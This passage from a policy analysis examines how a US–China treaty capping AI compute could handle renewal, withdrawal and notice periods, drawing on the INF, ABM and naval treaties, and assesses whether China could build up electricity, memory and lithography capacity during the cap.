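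A president might not be free to choose the easiest legal form for a compute cap. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is debatable whether a data centre counts as an armament, but Congress would probably have to act anyway to give the president authority over private companies. The best arrangement would be a treaty, or an agreement approved by both houses, that authorises repeated extensions in advance.

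In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides by majority whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies those it approves. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements. Amendments follow much the same route. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months and the Communist Party's leaders control the outcome, so they can renew quickly or delay for as long as they like. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, for example, and has still not ratified it.

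An American president can plausibly tell Beijing that the Senate would reject a concession, while Xi can't easily say the same about China's legislature. But the Senate also makes an American promise to renew the cap less believable.

### Conditions that either government could manipulate

A treaty could make renewal depend on factual conditions, so that neither government could veto it at will. Three conditions are natural candidates for a compute cap, but a government that wanted a particular outcome could influence all of them.

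The first condition for renewal is a clean compliance record, so the cap continues unless inspectors have found a serious violation. A government that wanted the cap to end could then commit a violation, or accuse the other side too close to the deadline for inspectors to check. The agreement should let only the injured party refuse renewal on this ground, and should exclude accusations made in the last few months before the deadline unless inspectors have confirmed them. A government that wanted the cap to continue would be tempted to overlook violations.

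Progress in safety is closer to the purpose of the cap, but the two governments would face Finke's difficulty in defining it, now with a deadline. A government eager to resume training could choose easy tests or let its companies train models specifically to pass them. A government that wanted more delay could withhold its best safety research or keep finding new problems for researchers to solve first. The two governments could reduce such manipulation by settling the tests early, keeping some of them secret from developers, and letting each side's experts attack the other's models. The tests would still cover only models that could be trained under the cap.

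Membership by other countries seems a more objective condition because anyone can count ratifications, but if the cap lapses unless certain countries join, each of them has a veto and can demand concessions for joining. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 brought the number still missing to nine. Washington or Beijing could also quietly encourage a friendly country to stay out, then use its absence to justify letting the cap expire.

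The more flexible 1936 London Naval Treaty let Britain, France and the United States exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did so first. When Japan refused to disclose its shipbuilding plans in 1938, they raised the maximum size of battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the rest of the treaty. The United States and China could likewise respond to an outside competitor by raising one threshold in a compute cap by a set amount.

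All three conditions would work better as evidence for a decision than as automatic triggers. Inspectors and technical experts from both countries could publish a joint report on them about eighteen months before expiry, including any disagreements. Each government would then have six months to decide before the one-year deadline. Either could refuse to renew, but a government that refused after a favourable report would have to explain why.

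## Setting the grounds and notice for withdrawal: the lesson of the INF Treaty

A government may want to leave a compute cap long before the next renewal date. Arms control treaties usually allow this through a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must name those events and then wait for a notice period to end before it can leave. The United States used such a clause in 2019 to leave the INF Treaty, which had no end date.

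### How a treaty with no end date ended

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The ban was permanent, but the right to inspect each other's missile sites expired in 2001, after thirteen years.

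US intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account of how Russia disguised the tests. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. An AI developer could similarly try to split one large training run into several smaller ones and declare them separately.

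The United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008 but did not publicly accuse Russia until July 2014. Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia admitted having it but said its maximum range was less than 480 kilometres. Russia also made accusations, notably that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve any of these disputes.

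Washington also wanted to leave because of China, which had never been a party to the treaty and had deployed thousands of land-based missiles with ranges the treaty banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). President Trump cited both Russia's violation and China's absence when he announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would leave. Some analysts replied that American ships and aircraft could already carry the missiles needed against China.

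On December 4, 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, after German Chancellor Angela Merkel and other European leaders had asked for more time. Talks in Geneva failed in January. Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States replied that a display could not show its range and insisted that Russia destroy it. On February 2, 2019, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its treaty obligations because of Russia's breach. Putin then suspended Russia's obligations too. The treaty ended on August 2. DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019) records that sixteen days later the Pentagon fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an island off California, and that it flew more than 500 kilometres.

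### What six months' notice achieved

The six-month notice period officially gave Russia a last chance to comply. Washington kept the right to revoke its notice and said it would consider doing so if Russia complied, according to a statement of the American case in The Moscow Times. But both governments had already fixed their positions in Geneva, and CityNews' *US and Russia end missile treaty as new threats emerge* (2019) reported that neither made serious efforts to save the treaty.

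The notice period did not keep the ban fully in force, because both governments had suspended their duties on its first day. The United States waited until August to test a missile, but by its own reading of the law it could have done so in February. A compute cap with a twelve-month notice period and an unrestricted right to suspend would have the same weakness, because a government in a hurry would allege a breach and suspend at once. Russia suspended New START in 2023 even though that treaty had no provision for suspension. The cap should allow suspension only after inspectors have confirmed a serious breach, and should keep inspections going in the meantime. A government could ignore these terms, but it would be openly violating the cap and could not claim a legal right to suspend.

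The Pentagon used the six months to prepare. In March 2019 it announced that it would test a cruise missile in August. It also asked Congress for nearly $100 million to develop three missile systems that the treaty banned, according to Reif and Bugos's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. Research had begun in December 2017, and the administration considered it lawful under the treaty. Even so, Defense Secretary Mark Esper described the programmes as "in the early stages" on the day the treaty ended, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Withdraws From Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019).

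The Congressional Research Service estimated that the US cruise missile might be ready to deploy 18 months after its test, and that a new ballistic missile would take at least five years. Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729, so the six-month notice period was much too short for the United States to catch up. The United States chose when to withdraw, but it would have faced the same delay if Russia had given notice instead.

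After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States did. Washington and its allies rejected this almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Putin added an offer of mutual inspections in 2020, and the Biden administration was willing to discuss the subject in early 2022, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine. On August 4, 2025, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) lists the American deployments Russia cited, including the Army's Typhon launcher in the Philippines and Australia. Typhon uses a variant of the launcher that Moscow had complained about in Romania, so equipment with a permitted use could also serve a banned one, as is true of nearly every AI chip.

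Russia's promise lasted six years without inspections, and open-source analysts think it may have added another 9M729 battalion since 2019. A similar promise about compute would do little to reassure a government that already suspected the other of cheating.

### Governments judge their own reasons

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty shows how much a supreme-interests clause permits. The treaty, signed in 1972, restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. In the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited two extraordinary events: other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and some states were developing long-range missiles. It did not accuse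 Russia of anything.

Putin called the US decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake, but he accepted that the treaty gave the United States the right to leave and said the decision did not threaten Russia's security (Atomic Archive's *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001)). The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty against missiles with multiple warheads that had never come into force (Democracy Now!'s *Russia Withdraws from START II* (2002)).

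The clause applies if a party "decides" that its supreme interests are in danger, so no court or treaty body could have overruled Bush. Under a compute cap, a government could cite a third country's chip purchases, a breakthrough in training methods, or new evidence that AI was safer than it had feared. The drafters could list the acceptable grounds, but a government that wanted to leave would describe its reasons to fit the list. If some grounds carried a shorter notice period, every departing government would claim one of those. Requiring a government to state its reasons is still useful because it gives the other side a specific complaint to answer during the six or twelve months of notice.

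North Korea exploited another weakness, this time in the NPT's requirement of three months' notice. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and argued that only one day of its notice was left to run. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but neither the legal dispute nor the sanctions stopped the nuclear programme.

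The drafters of a compute cap can easily prevent this by requiring a government that revokes or pauses its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period. Otherwise, a government could serve all but the last day of the period while relations were calm, pause its notice, and later withdraw with one day's warning.

### How long the notice should be

Notice periods in past treaties vary widely. The last column of the table shows how long the remaining party would be exposed, on the invented assumptions that it needs twelve months to respond and that the departing party needs one month after the limits end to train a dangerous model.

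| Notice | Where it appears | Remaining party exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START, NPT, Biological Weapons Convention | 8 months |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 7 months |
| 6 months | INF Treaty, ABM Treaty, START I | 5 months |
| 12 months | MIRI draft, Outer Space Treaty, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Not exposed |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | Not exposed |

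Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario that would make a government withdraw. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country could pull ahead. Finke assumes that the limit roughly equals what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of a frontier facility took about four. Finke chooses the shorter figure so that members are free by the time even the fastest builder finishes.

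*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 international agreements, and Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of their notice periods. Governments have therefore usually accepted longer waits, though mostly on subjects that change more slowly than AI.

The derivation depends heavily on where the limit is. At the limit MIRI proposes, 10^24 FLOP, an outsider would not need a new data centre. Fewer than 800 H100s running at half their peak speed could finish a training run of that size in a month, and they would fit in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction times would fall if the smallest facility covered by the agreement were easier to build. Under MIRI's limit, the same reasoning would give a notice period of weeks, so four months would be too long.

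It also assumes that the members cannot predict or prevent an outsider's purchases. Both the United States and China have reason to watch who buys large numbers of chips, and the United States already controls exports of the best ones. If a member learned of an order six months before construction began, it could give notice then and be free of the cap well before the outsider finished building, even with a nine-month notice period.

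Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But any member could end that treaty on two years' notice without giving a reason, so it is better evidence for a long notice period than for having no exit. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The United States, Britain and France used the two years to negotiate the 1936 London treaty, while Japan designed battleships almost twice as heavy as the old limit allowed.

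A long notice period protects the party that stays. Let R be the time the remaining party needs to respond once it detects that the other is leaving, including the time its government takes to decide, and let B be the departing party's breakout time. The remaining party is not left behind if the notice period N is long enough that

N ≥ R − B

Under a limit on training runs, B could be a month or less, so the safe choice is a notice period, N, longer than the response time, R. Nobody knows when the treaty is signed which country will leave, so the drafters have to use the slower party's response time. Suppose American companies needed 12 months to respond and Chinese companies needed five, with B at one month. China would need four months' notice of an American exit, and the United States would need 11 months' notice of a Chinese one. Separate notice periods would be more precise but would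 look humiliating to one of the countries, so both would get 11 months or more.

R would depend on the type of cap. If the cap limited only training runs, the remaining party would have its chips in place and might need just a few months to assemble data, software and a team with recent experience. If the cap limited each country's stock of chips, the response would include buying chips and building data centres, which could take more than a year. The INF case suggests adding time for hesitation. American agencies had suspicions about the 9M729 in 2008, but Congress did not order work on an American equivalent until its defence bill for 2018.

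The rule covers only a government that gives honest notice. If a government has already trained a banned model in secret, the other side has to rely on inspections for protection. A very long notice period could encourage cheating, since a government that could not wait two years might prefer to violate the cap secretly.

No single notice period serves both of these purposes when the outsider is fast and the remaining member is slow. If an outsider builds a data centre in four months and the notice period is twelve, a member that gives notice on the day construction starts remains bound for eight months after the data centre is finished. If the notice period is four months, the member that stays is exposed for seven months.

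The agreement could deal with outsiders and withdrawal in separate clauses. A member worried about an outsider needs a higher limit rather than a way out, and a clause like the one in the 1936 London Naval Treaty could provide it. Either government could trigger an increase for both of them one month after showing that an outsider has the chips to exceed the threshold. The notice period for withdrawal could then be twelve months, long enough to protect whichever party stays. A government might exaggerate an outsider's progress to get a higher limit, but the other government would get the same increase, so this would do less harm than a sudden withdrawal. The increase would still weaken the cap's protection against the dangers of AI itself, which is a reason to keep each step small.

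### Preparing during the notice period

The United States used both of its notice periods to prepare for the end of the treaty. Before the ABM Treaty ended, Boeing awarded a contract on April 16, 2002 for missile interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, with work to begin in mid-June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*. The treaty ended on June 13, and officials held the groundbreaking ceremony two days later. The Arms Control Association says the treaty would have allowed the site if it had been only for testing. Before the INF Treaty ended, the Army was developing a missile with a range of 499 kilometres, one kilometre below the banned range. The Congressional Research Service judged that the Army could extend that range with little difficulty, and the Army tested the missile beyond 499 kilometres in 2021.

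AI companies could prepare in the same way. They could collect training data, write the software, test it in runs just below the limit and reserve chips for the day the notice ran out. Banning these preparations in both countries would defeat the purpose of the notice, because a government planning to leave would prepare before announcing anything. The remaining party, which was not expecting an exit, would then be unable to prepare during the twelve months' notice, and its response time would start only when the limits ended. In the example with an American response time of 12 months, the United States would be exposed for 11 months despite a full year's warning.

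A ban on the departing party alone would protect the other side better, but it would make leaving dangerous even for a government with a good reason, since the remaining party could spend the year preparing to overtake it. Washington and Beijing might both see some value in the rule, because either could turn out to be the one that stayed, but a government that feared being trapped would be more likely to refuse the cap. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can see a new data centre, but they would struggle to tell software written for a permitted run from software written for a banned one.

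It seems better to allow preparation during the notice period but make it visible. A departing government should have to declare its chips, power supply and construction plans when it gives notice, and admit inspectors until the last day, so that the other side can judge how quickly it must respond. This rule would have helped little in 2019, because the Pentagon announced its test five months in advance anyway, but it would matter more to Washington if China were leaving.

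### MIRI's demand that a departing state give up its chips

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter terms. Article XV of their draft lets a country withdraw over extraordinary events with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must show that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, under the supervision of the treaty's technical body and executive council.

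A country that left would also remain subject to what the draft calls protective actions. If credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft asks members to accept such actions without reprisals if they are measured. Scher and colleagues say the disarmament duty goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The Energy Charter Treaty also binds members after they leave, but its duty to protect existing energy investments for another 20 years is far less of a burden than having to dismantle an industry.

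Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If so, a lawful exit followed by a race would be as bad as cheating, and the agreement needs barriers to leaving. A group of worried governments led by the United States and China could plausibly impose these terms on a smaller member, especially one that had received its chips through the agreement. But even a smaller member might resist, as Scher and colleagues recognise, since sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

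It is hard to imagine either great power accepting Article XV for itself. The sixteen-chip ceiling is so low that the duty would cover practically every commercial AI data centre, including those that only run existing models. With the hypothetical stocks used earlier, an American withdrawal would change the balance from 10 units against China's 4 to almost nothing against 4, and without chip-making equipment the United States could not easily rebuild. Leaving would be worse for it than staying in almost any circumstances, so the right to withdraw would have almost no practical use. A president would have to ask the Senate to approve these terms, and Beijing would have the same objection about its own withdrawal.

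The executive council is also a problem because its only initial members would be the United States and China. If one of them gave notice, either it could use its seat to block its own disarmament, or its rival would decide where its chips went.

Force would not make the clause credible between the United States and China. A nuclear power that had left the treaty would no longer be bound by the promise not to retaliate for a strike on its data centres, and both governments would know this when they signed. If leaving meant surrendering its chips, a determined government would break the treaty instead, and the other side would lose the year of warning that an easier exit would have provided.

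Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods, such as installing devices that let each country shut down the other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries. These would enforce the duty without an attack but would require the same acceptance at the start. If the two governments sign a treaty when they are less alarmed than MIRI assumes, the realistic duties are a full declaration, continued inspections and respect for the limits until the notice period ends.

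### Withdrawal by one president

The president would probably decide alone whether the United States withdrew. The Constitution says how the United States joins treaties but not how it leaves them. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising Beijing, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who held the power to end treaties. Galbraith (2018) describes leaving as legally easy but politically difficult for important agreements, and observes that presidents had rarely done it. At that point Trump had not withdrawn from any treaty approved by the Senate, but within a year he withdrew from the INF Treaty.

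Members of Congress tried both to hasten and to slow that exit, though the decision stayed with the president. The House passed language that would have ended the INF limits in American law if the president found Russia in violation, but the final defence bill for 2018 left it out. In November 2018, several Democratic senators proposed withholding money for new missiles until the administration named an ally willing to host them and reported on its diplomacy with Russia.

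Congress has since tried to restrict presidents' power to withdraw from treaties, with mixed results. A 2019 law required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States could begin leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites. The Trump administration notified the other members in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law approving a compute cap could require the same approval for withdrawal, though a president might also challenge that requirement as unconstitutional.

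The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress can both ratify and end treaties, but the Party's leaders control it. Washington would therefore have no more protection from a sudden Chinese decision to withdraw than Beijing would have from an American one.

A long notice period can give a second president a say in whether to withdraw. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's waiting periods delayed the exit until November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost, and Biden soon reversed it. If a compute cap required twelve months' notice, a withdrawal announced in a president's final year would still be pending when the next president took office, and the new president could revoke it before the limits ended.

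## Judging the fear of a Chinese build-up after the cap ends

Many Americans who oppose a compute cap fear that China would comply until the cap expired, spend the term building whatever the limits did not cover, and then out-build the United States. Notice periods would not address this fear, because they protect against a surprise exit. Better inspections would not prevent such a surge either, because it would involve no cheating.

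### The American argument

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will hold American companies to the rules. They add that China knows it is behind in AI models and hardware, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. They oppose any treaty, so they do not discuss expiry, but their point about speeding up applies there too, because a country that is behind benefits from any period in which it advances while its rival stands still.

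MIRI wants a treaty but shares part of this worry. In the notes to its earlier draft, from If Anyone Builds It, MIRI says it would be especially concerning if a country joined, built up an AI chip supply chain and then withdrew. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a chip industry can keep making new ones for many. The draft therefore presumes that members may sell each other chips, but makes no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues raise the same concern in the later draft.

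Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, bases his distrust of China on the 2024 dialogue. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. Friedman, who doubts the AI 2040 plan for other reasons, thinks the Chinese state has considerable capacity to finance infrastructure, direct companies, allocate land and power, and mobilise industry.

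Together these points make a serious argument, because the parts of an AI build-up take different amounts of time. Power stations and chip factories take years, and the machines inside the factories can take decades to develop. A data centre takes months and a training run takes weeks. A cap on training runs or finished chips restricts only the quick steps, so a patient government can complete the slow ones first. Few American boards would pay for a factory whose extra output nobody could lawfully use until a date that two governments might postpone, but Beijing can tell its companies to build despite that risk.

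China would then start the post-cap period building quickly and the United States slowly, and under the formula used earlier, that combination leads to early overtaking. Today's gap in chips is weak evidence of whether this could happen. The relevant evidence is how fast each country can add each ingredient.

### Electricity and buildings

The strongest support for the fear comes from electricity. An online critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A lists power plants, transformers and electricity among the many products in which China leads the United States. In 2025 China added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly ten times as much as the United States. Most of it was solar and wind, which run only part of the time, so growth in electricity consumption is a fairer comparison. Chinese consumption rose by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, around five times the American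 increase.

One year's growth in Chinese electricity use, 500 terawatt-hours, is equivalent to 57 gigawatts of continuous power. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so that growth could run about 40 million of them. Factories, homes and electric cars take most of it, but a tenth would still power 4 million chips, well over twice the number that Chinese makers delivered in 2025.

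A shortage of buildings is unlikely to hold China back either, because Chinese builders could probably match the four-month construction record that Finke cites. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026) describes overbuilding, low utilisation and cancelled projects. Some of those half-empty data halls were poor investments, but they would still be useful to a government that wanted to add compute quickly.

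American developers have the money and the chips, but they often wait years for a grid connection, and many now install gas turbines on site to avoid the queue. If a cap ended tomorrow, the United States would be short of power and China would be short of chips. A term of several years would give each country time to work on its shortage. The power shortage is easier to fix, because gas turbines, solar panels and batteries are ordinary products that anyone can order.

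### Chips and the memory attached to them

China makes AI chips much more slowly than the United States and its suppliers do. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places Huawei's new 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, announced in 2022 and 2023.

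Counting chips misses much of Nvidia's lead over Huawei, because Nvidia's chips keep improving. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei's output would rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Measured in computing power, Huawei's production would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Epoch AI puts the 2026 figure below 4%, even after counting stockpiled and smuggled parts. McGuire, who also writes for the Council on Foreign Relations and favours tighter export controls, says China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year.

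All of these estimates are uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reported in July 2025 that US government sources expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more, at least three and a half times as many. If Huawei's true share in 2026 were three and a half times Epoch AI's ceiling, it would still be only 14%.

These are yearly outputs, so they measure how fast each side builds. At 4%, Huawei's output would have to grow 25-fold relative to Nvidia's to match it. That would take a little under five years if Huawei's share doubled every year, and more than nine if it doubled every two years. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the share to shrink, but it assumed that nothing would interrupt Nvidia's growth.

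Huawei's biggest constraint at present is memory. An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two or three companies outside China dominate HBM production. The United States restricted exports of all current HBM to China in December 2024, but the press had reported the plan six months earlier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that this gave Huawei ample time to stockpile HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

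China is working hard on the problem. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, announced mass production on its fifth-generation process in September 2026. It presents this as part of a growing Chinese capacity to innovate across the whole supply chain. Two months later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

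The processors themselves are less scarce than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year, though it won't, because it also has to make phone chips. China could still stockpile processors while HBM was short, and its output of finished AI chips would jump once enough HBM arrived. A treaty that counted only finished chips would miss the stockpiled processors.

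Even a large number of Chinese chips would not immediately give China a frontier training programme. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* observes that China's domestic chip supply is split among many developers and prone to defects, both of which make very large training runs harder. Beijing could overcome the split by ordering companies to pool their chips, but reducing the defects would take engineering work.

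### Lithography

Once China has enough memory, the limit becomes the quality of its processors and the machines that make them. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), focuses its light through a layer of water. A DUV machine can make chips at the level the industry calls 7 nanometres by printing in several passes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached that level in 2018 and is now at 2 nanometres.

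No EUV machine has legally entered China, because the Netherlands blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure. Controls on DUV machines are looser. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and that some Chinese factories can still buy an older immersion model. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is intended to stop these sales.

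Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had started producing its own immersion DUV lithography machines, with limited commercial use to follow. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives a rate of only five lithography machines a year, against 130 for ASML. At that rate, China would need 36 years to build as many machines as it imported in those four years. However, James also finds that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in machines for etching chips and depositing material on them, which is a reason not to be complacent.

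EUV is further away. According to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce, China assembled a prototype in late 2025 using parts from older ASML systems. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though many observers consider 2030 more realistic. The Shanghai company Langdao Silex has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises a commercial one within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the light source's reported performance falls far short of what a factory needs, and that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile and should be lifted.

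A working prototype is a poor guide to when mass production will start. Low and colleagues say ASML had "pre-commercial" EUV machines from 2006 until 2019. If China also took thirteen years from its prototype, it would leave that stage in 2038. Their baseline forecast, also drawn from ASML's history, is the late 2030s for EUV machines at commercial scale and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. Both dates could come earlier, because Chinese engineers can copy what ASML had to discover and have more state funding. The industry analyst Dylan Patel expects fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030.

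### What a five-year or ten-year term would change

Suppose a cap took effect at the start of 2028. The table shows which obstacles China would probably still face when it ended.

| Obstacle for China | When it might ease | Cap ending in 2033 | Cap ending in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and buildings | Already eased | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| High-bandwidth memory | Around 2030 | Mostly gone | Gone |
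| Its own immersion DUV machines in quantity | Mid-2030s, perhaps earlier | Probably still an obstacle | Probably gone |
| Its own EUV machines in quantity | Late 2030s | Still an obstacle | In doubt |

Memory would therefore limit a Chinese surge if a cap ended in the next few years, and lithography would limit one in 2033. By then China might be able to make AI chips in large numbers, but using old manufacturing processes. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030 even if Huawei and the Chinese memory makers meet their targets. A surge in 2033 could narrow the gap quickly without closing it.

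By 2038, China might be able to replace every part of the supply chain that the United States controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the "half-life" of Western chokepoints is five to ten years, and think strict controls could achieve the longer figure. Taken literally, these half-lives mean that Western countries would keep 50% to 71% of their present advantage after five years, and 25% to 50% after ten. Nobody can measure the advantage that precisely, but the estimates, like the lithography forecasts, suggest that a ten-year term is considerably riskier for Washington than a five-year one.

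All of this depends on the treaty leaving the export controls in place. Rhodium Group expected in 2025 that the Trump administration would bargain over chip sales but keep its controls on chipmaking equipment. The administration decided that December to allow H200 sales, which fits the first half of that prediction. If Beijing obtained ASML machines in exchange for agreeing to a cap, the dates in the table's lithography rows would come years earlier.

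China would pursue chip self-sufficiency even without a treaty. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off its chip supply at any time, and Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that a temporary pause in export controls does not change this expectation. Factories that China would have built anyway are therefore not a result of the cap. The cap's main disadvantage for Washington is that the United States would forgo whatever it would otherwise have built in the same years.

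The size of that harm depends mainly on what the cap limits. A limit on training runs alone would do little harm, because Nvidia and its suppliers would keep expanding to meet ordinary demand. A limit on each country's stock of chips would do much more. Suppose American companies had been doubling their stock every year and had reached 10 units, 5 of them bought in the last year before the cap. If chips last four years, replacing them afterwards would take only 2.5 units a year, so orders would halve when suppliers had expected them to double. TSMC and the memory makers would sell their spare capacity to phone and computer companies and postpone new factories.

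The same limit would hurt Chinese factories less, because China could keep them busy by replacing foreign chips one for one with its own, without exceeding its ceiling. The American fear is therefore weakly justified for a short limit on training runs and strongly justified for a long limit on chip stocks, with the other combinations in between.

China could also make the United States less secure without overtaking it. In Gan's model, a follower with less compute than the leader needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, while a follower with equal compute needs 4.4 months. With equal compute, the leader also needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter a secret advance. A decade of permitted construction could give China as much compute as the United States while the cap was still in force.

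### American building, idle capacity and Chinese fears

American companies are also building quickly. Chan (2026) told Congress in April, in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, that four American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. This comparison exaggerates the gap because other Chinese companies also spend heavily, but the gap is still very large. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put total American compute at ten times China's, with the lead growing.

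In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers largely build on American advances. After several years in which nobody trained larger models, China would have fewer American ideas to copy. When the cap ended, China could have more chips than before but no clear lead in knowing how to use them.

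Another reply to the surge argument is that spare capacity costs money, which is true of AI chips. If new chips became twice as good every two years, a chip that China stored at the start of a five-year term would do less than a fifth of the work of a new one by the end, so stockpiling makes sense only in the last year or so. Empty data centres lose money too, although the building and its power supply last much longer than chips.

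The reply is much less convincing for factories and power stations, because they need not stand idle during the term. A memory factory can sell to phone makers and a power station can supply a steelworks, and both are available for AI when the cap ends. China's memory companies had a record year in 2026 without selling HBM in volume. That is close to the ideal preparation for a surge, because it is profitable, lawful and useful later.

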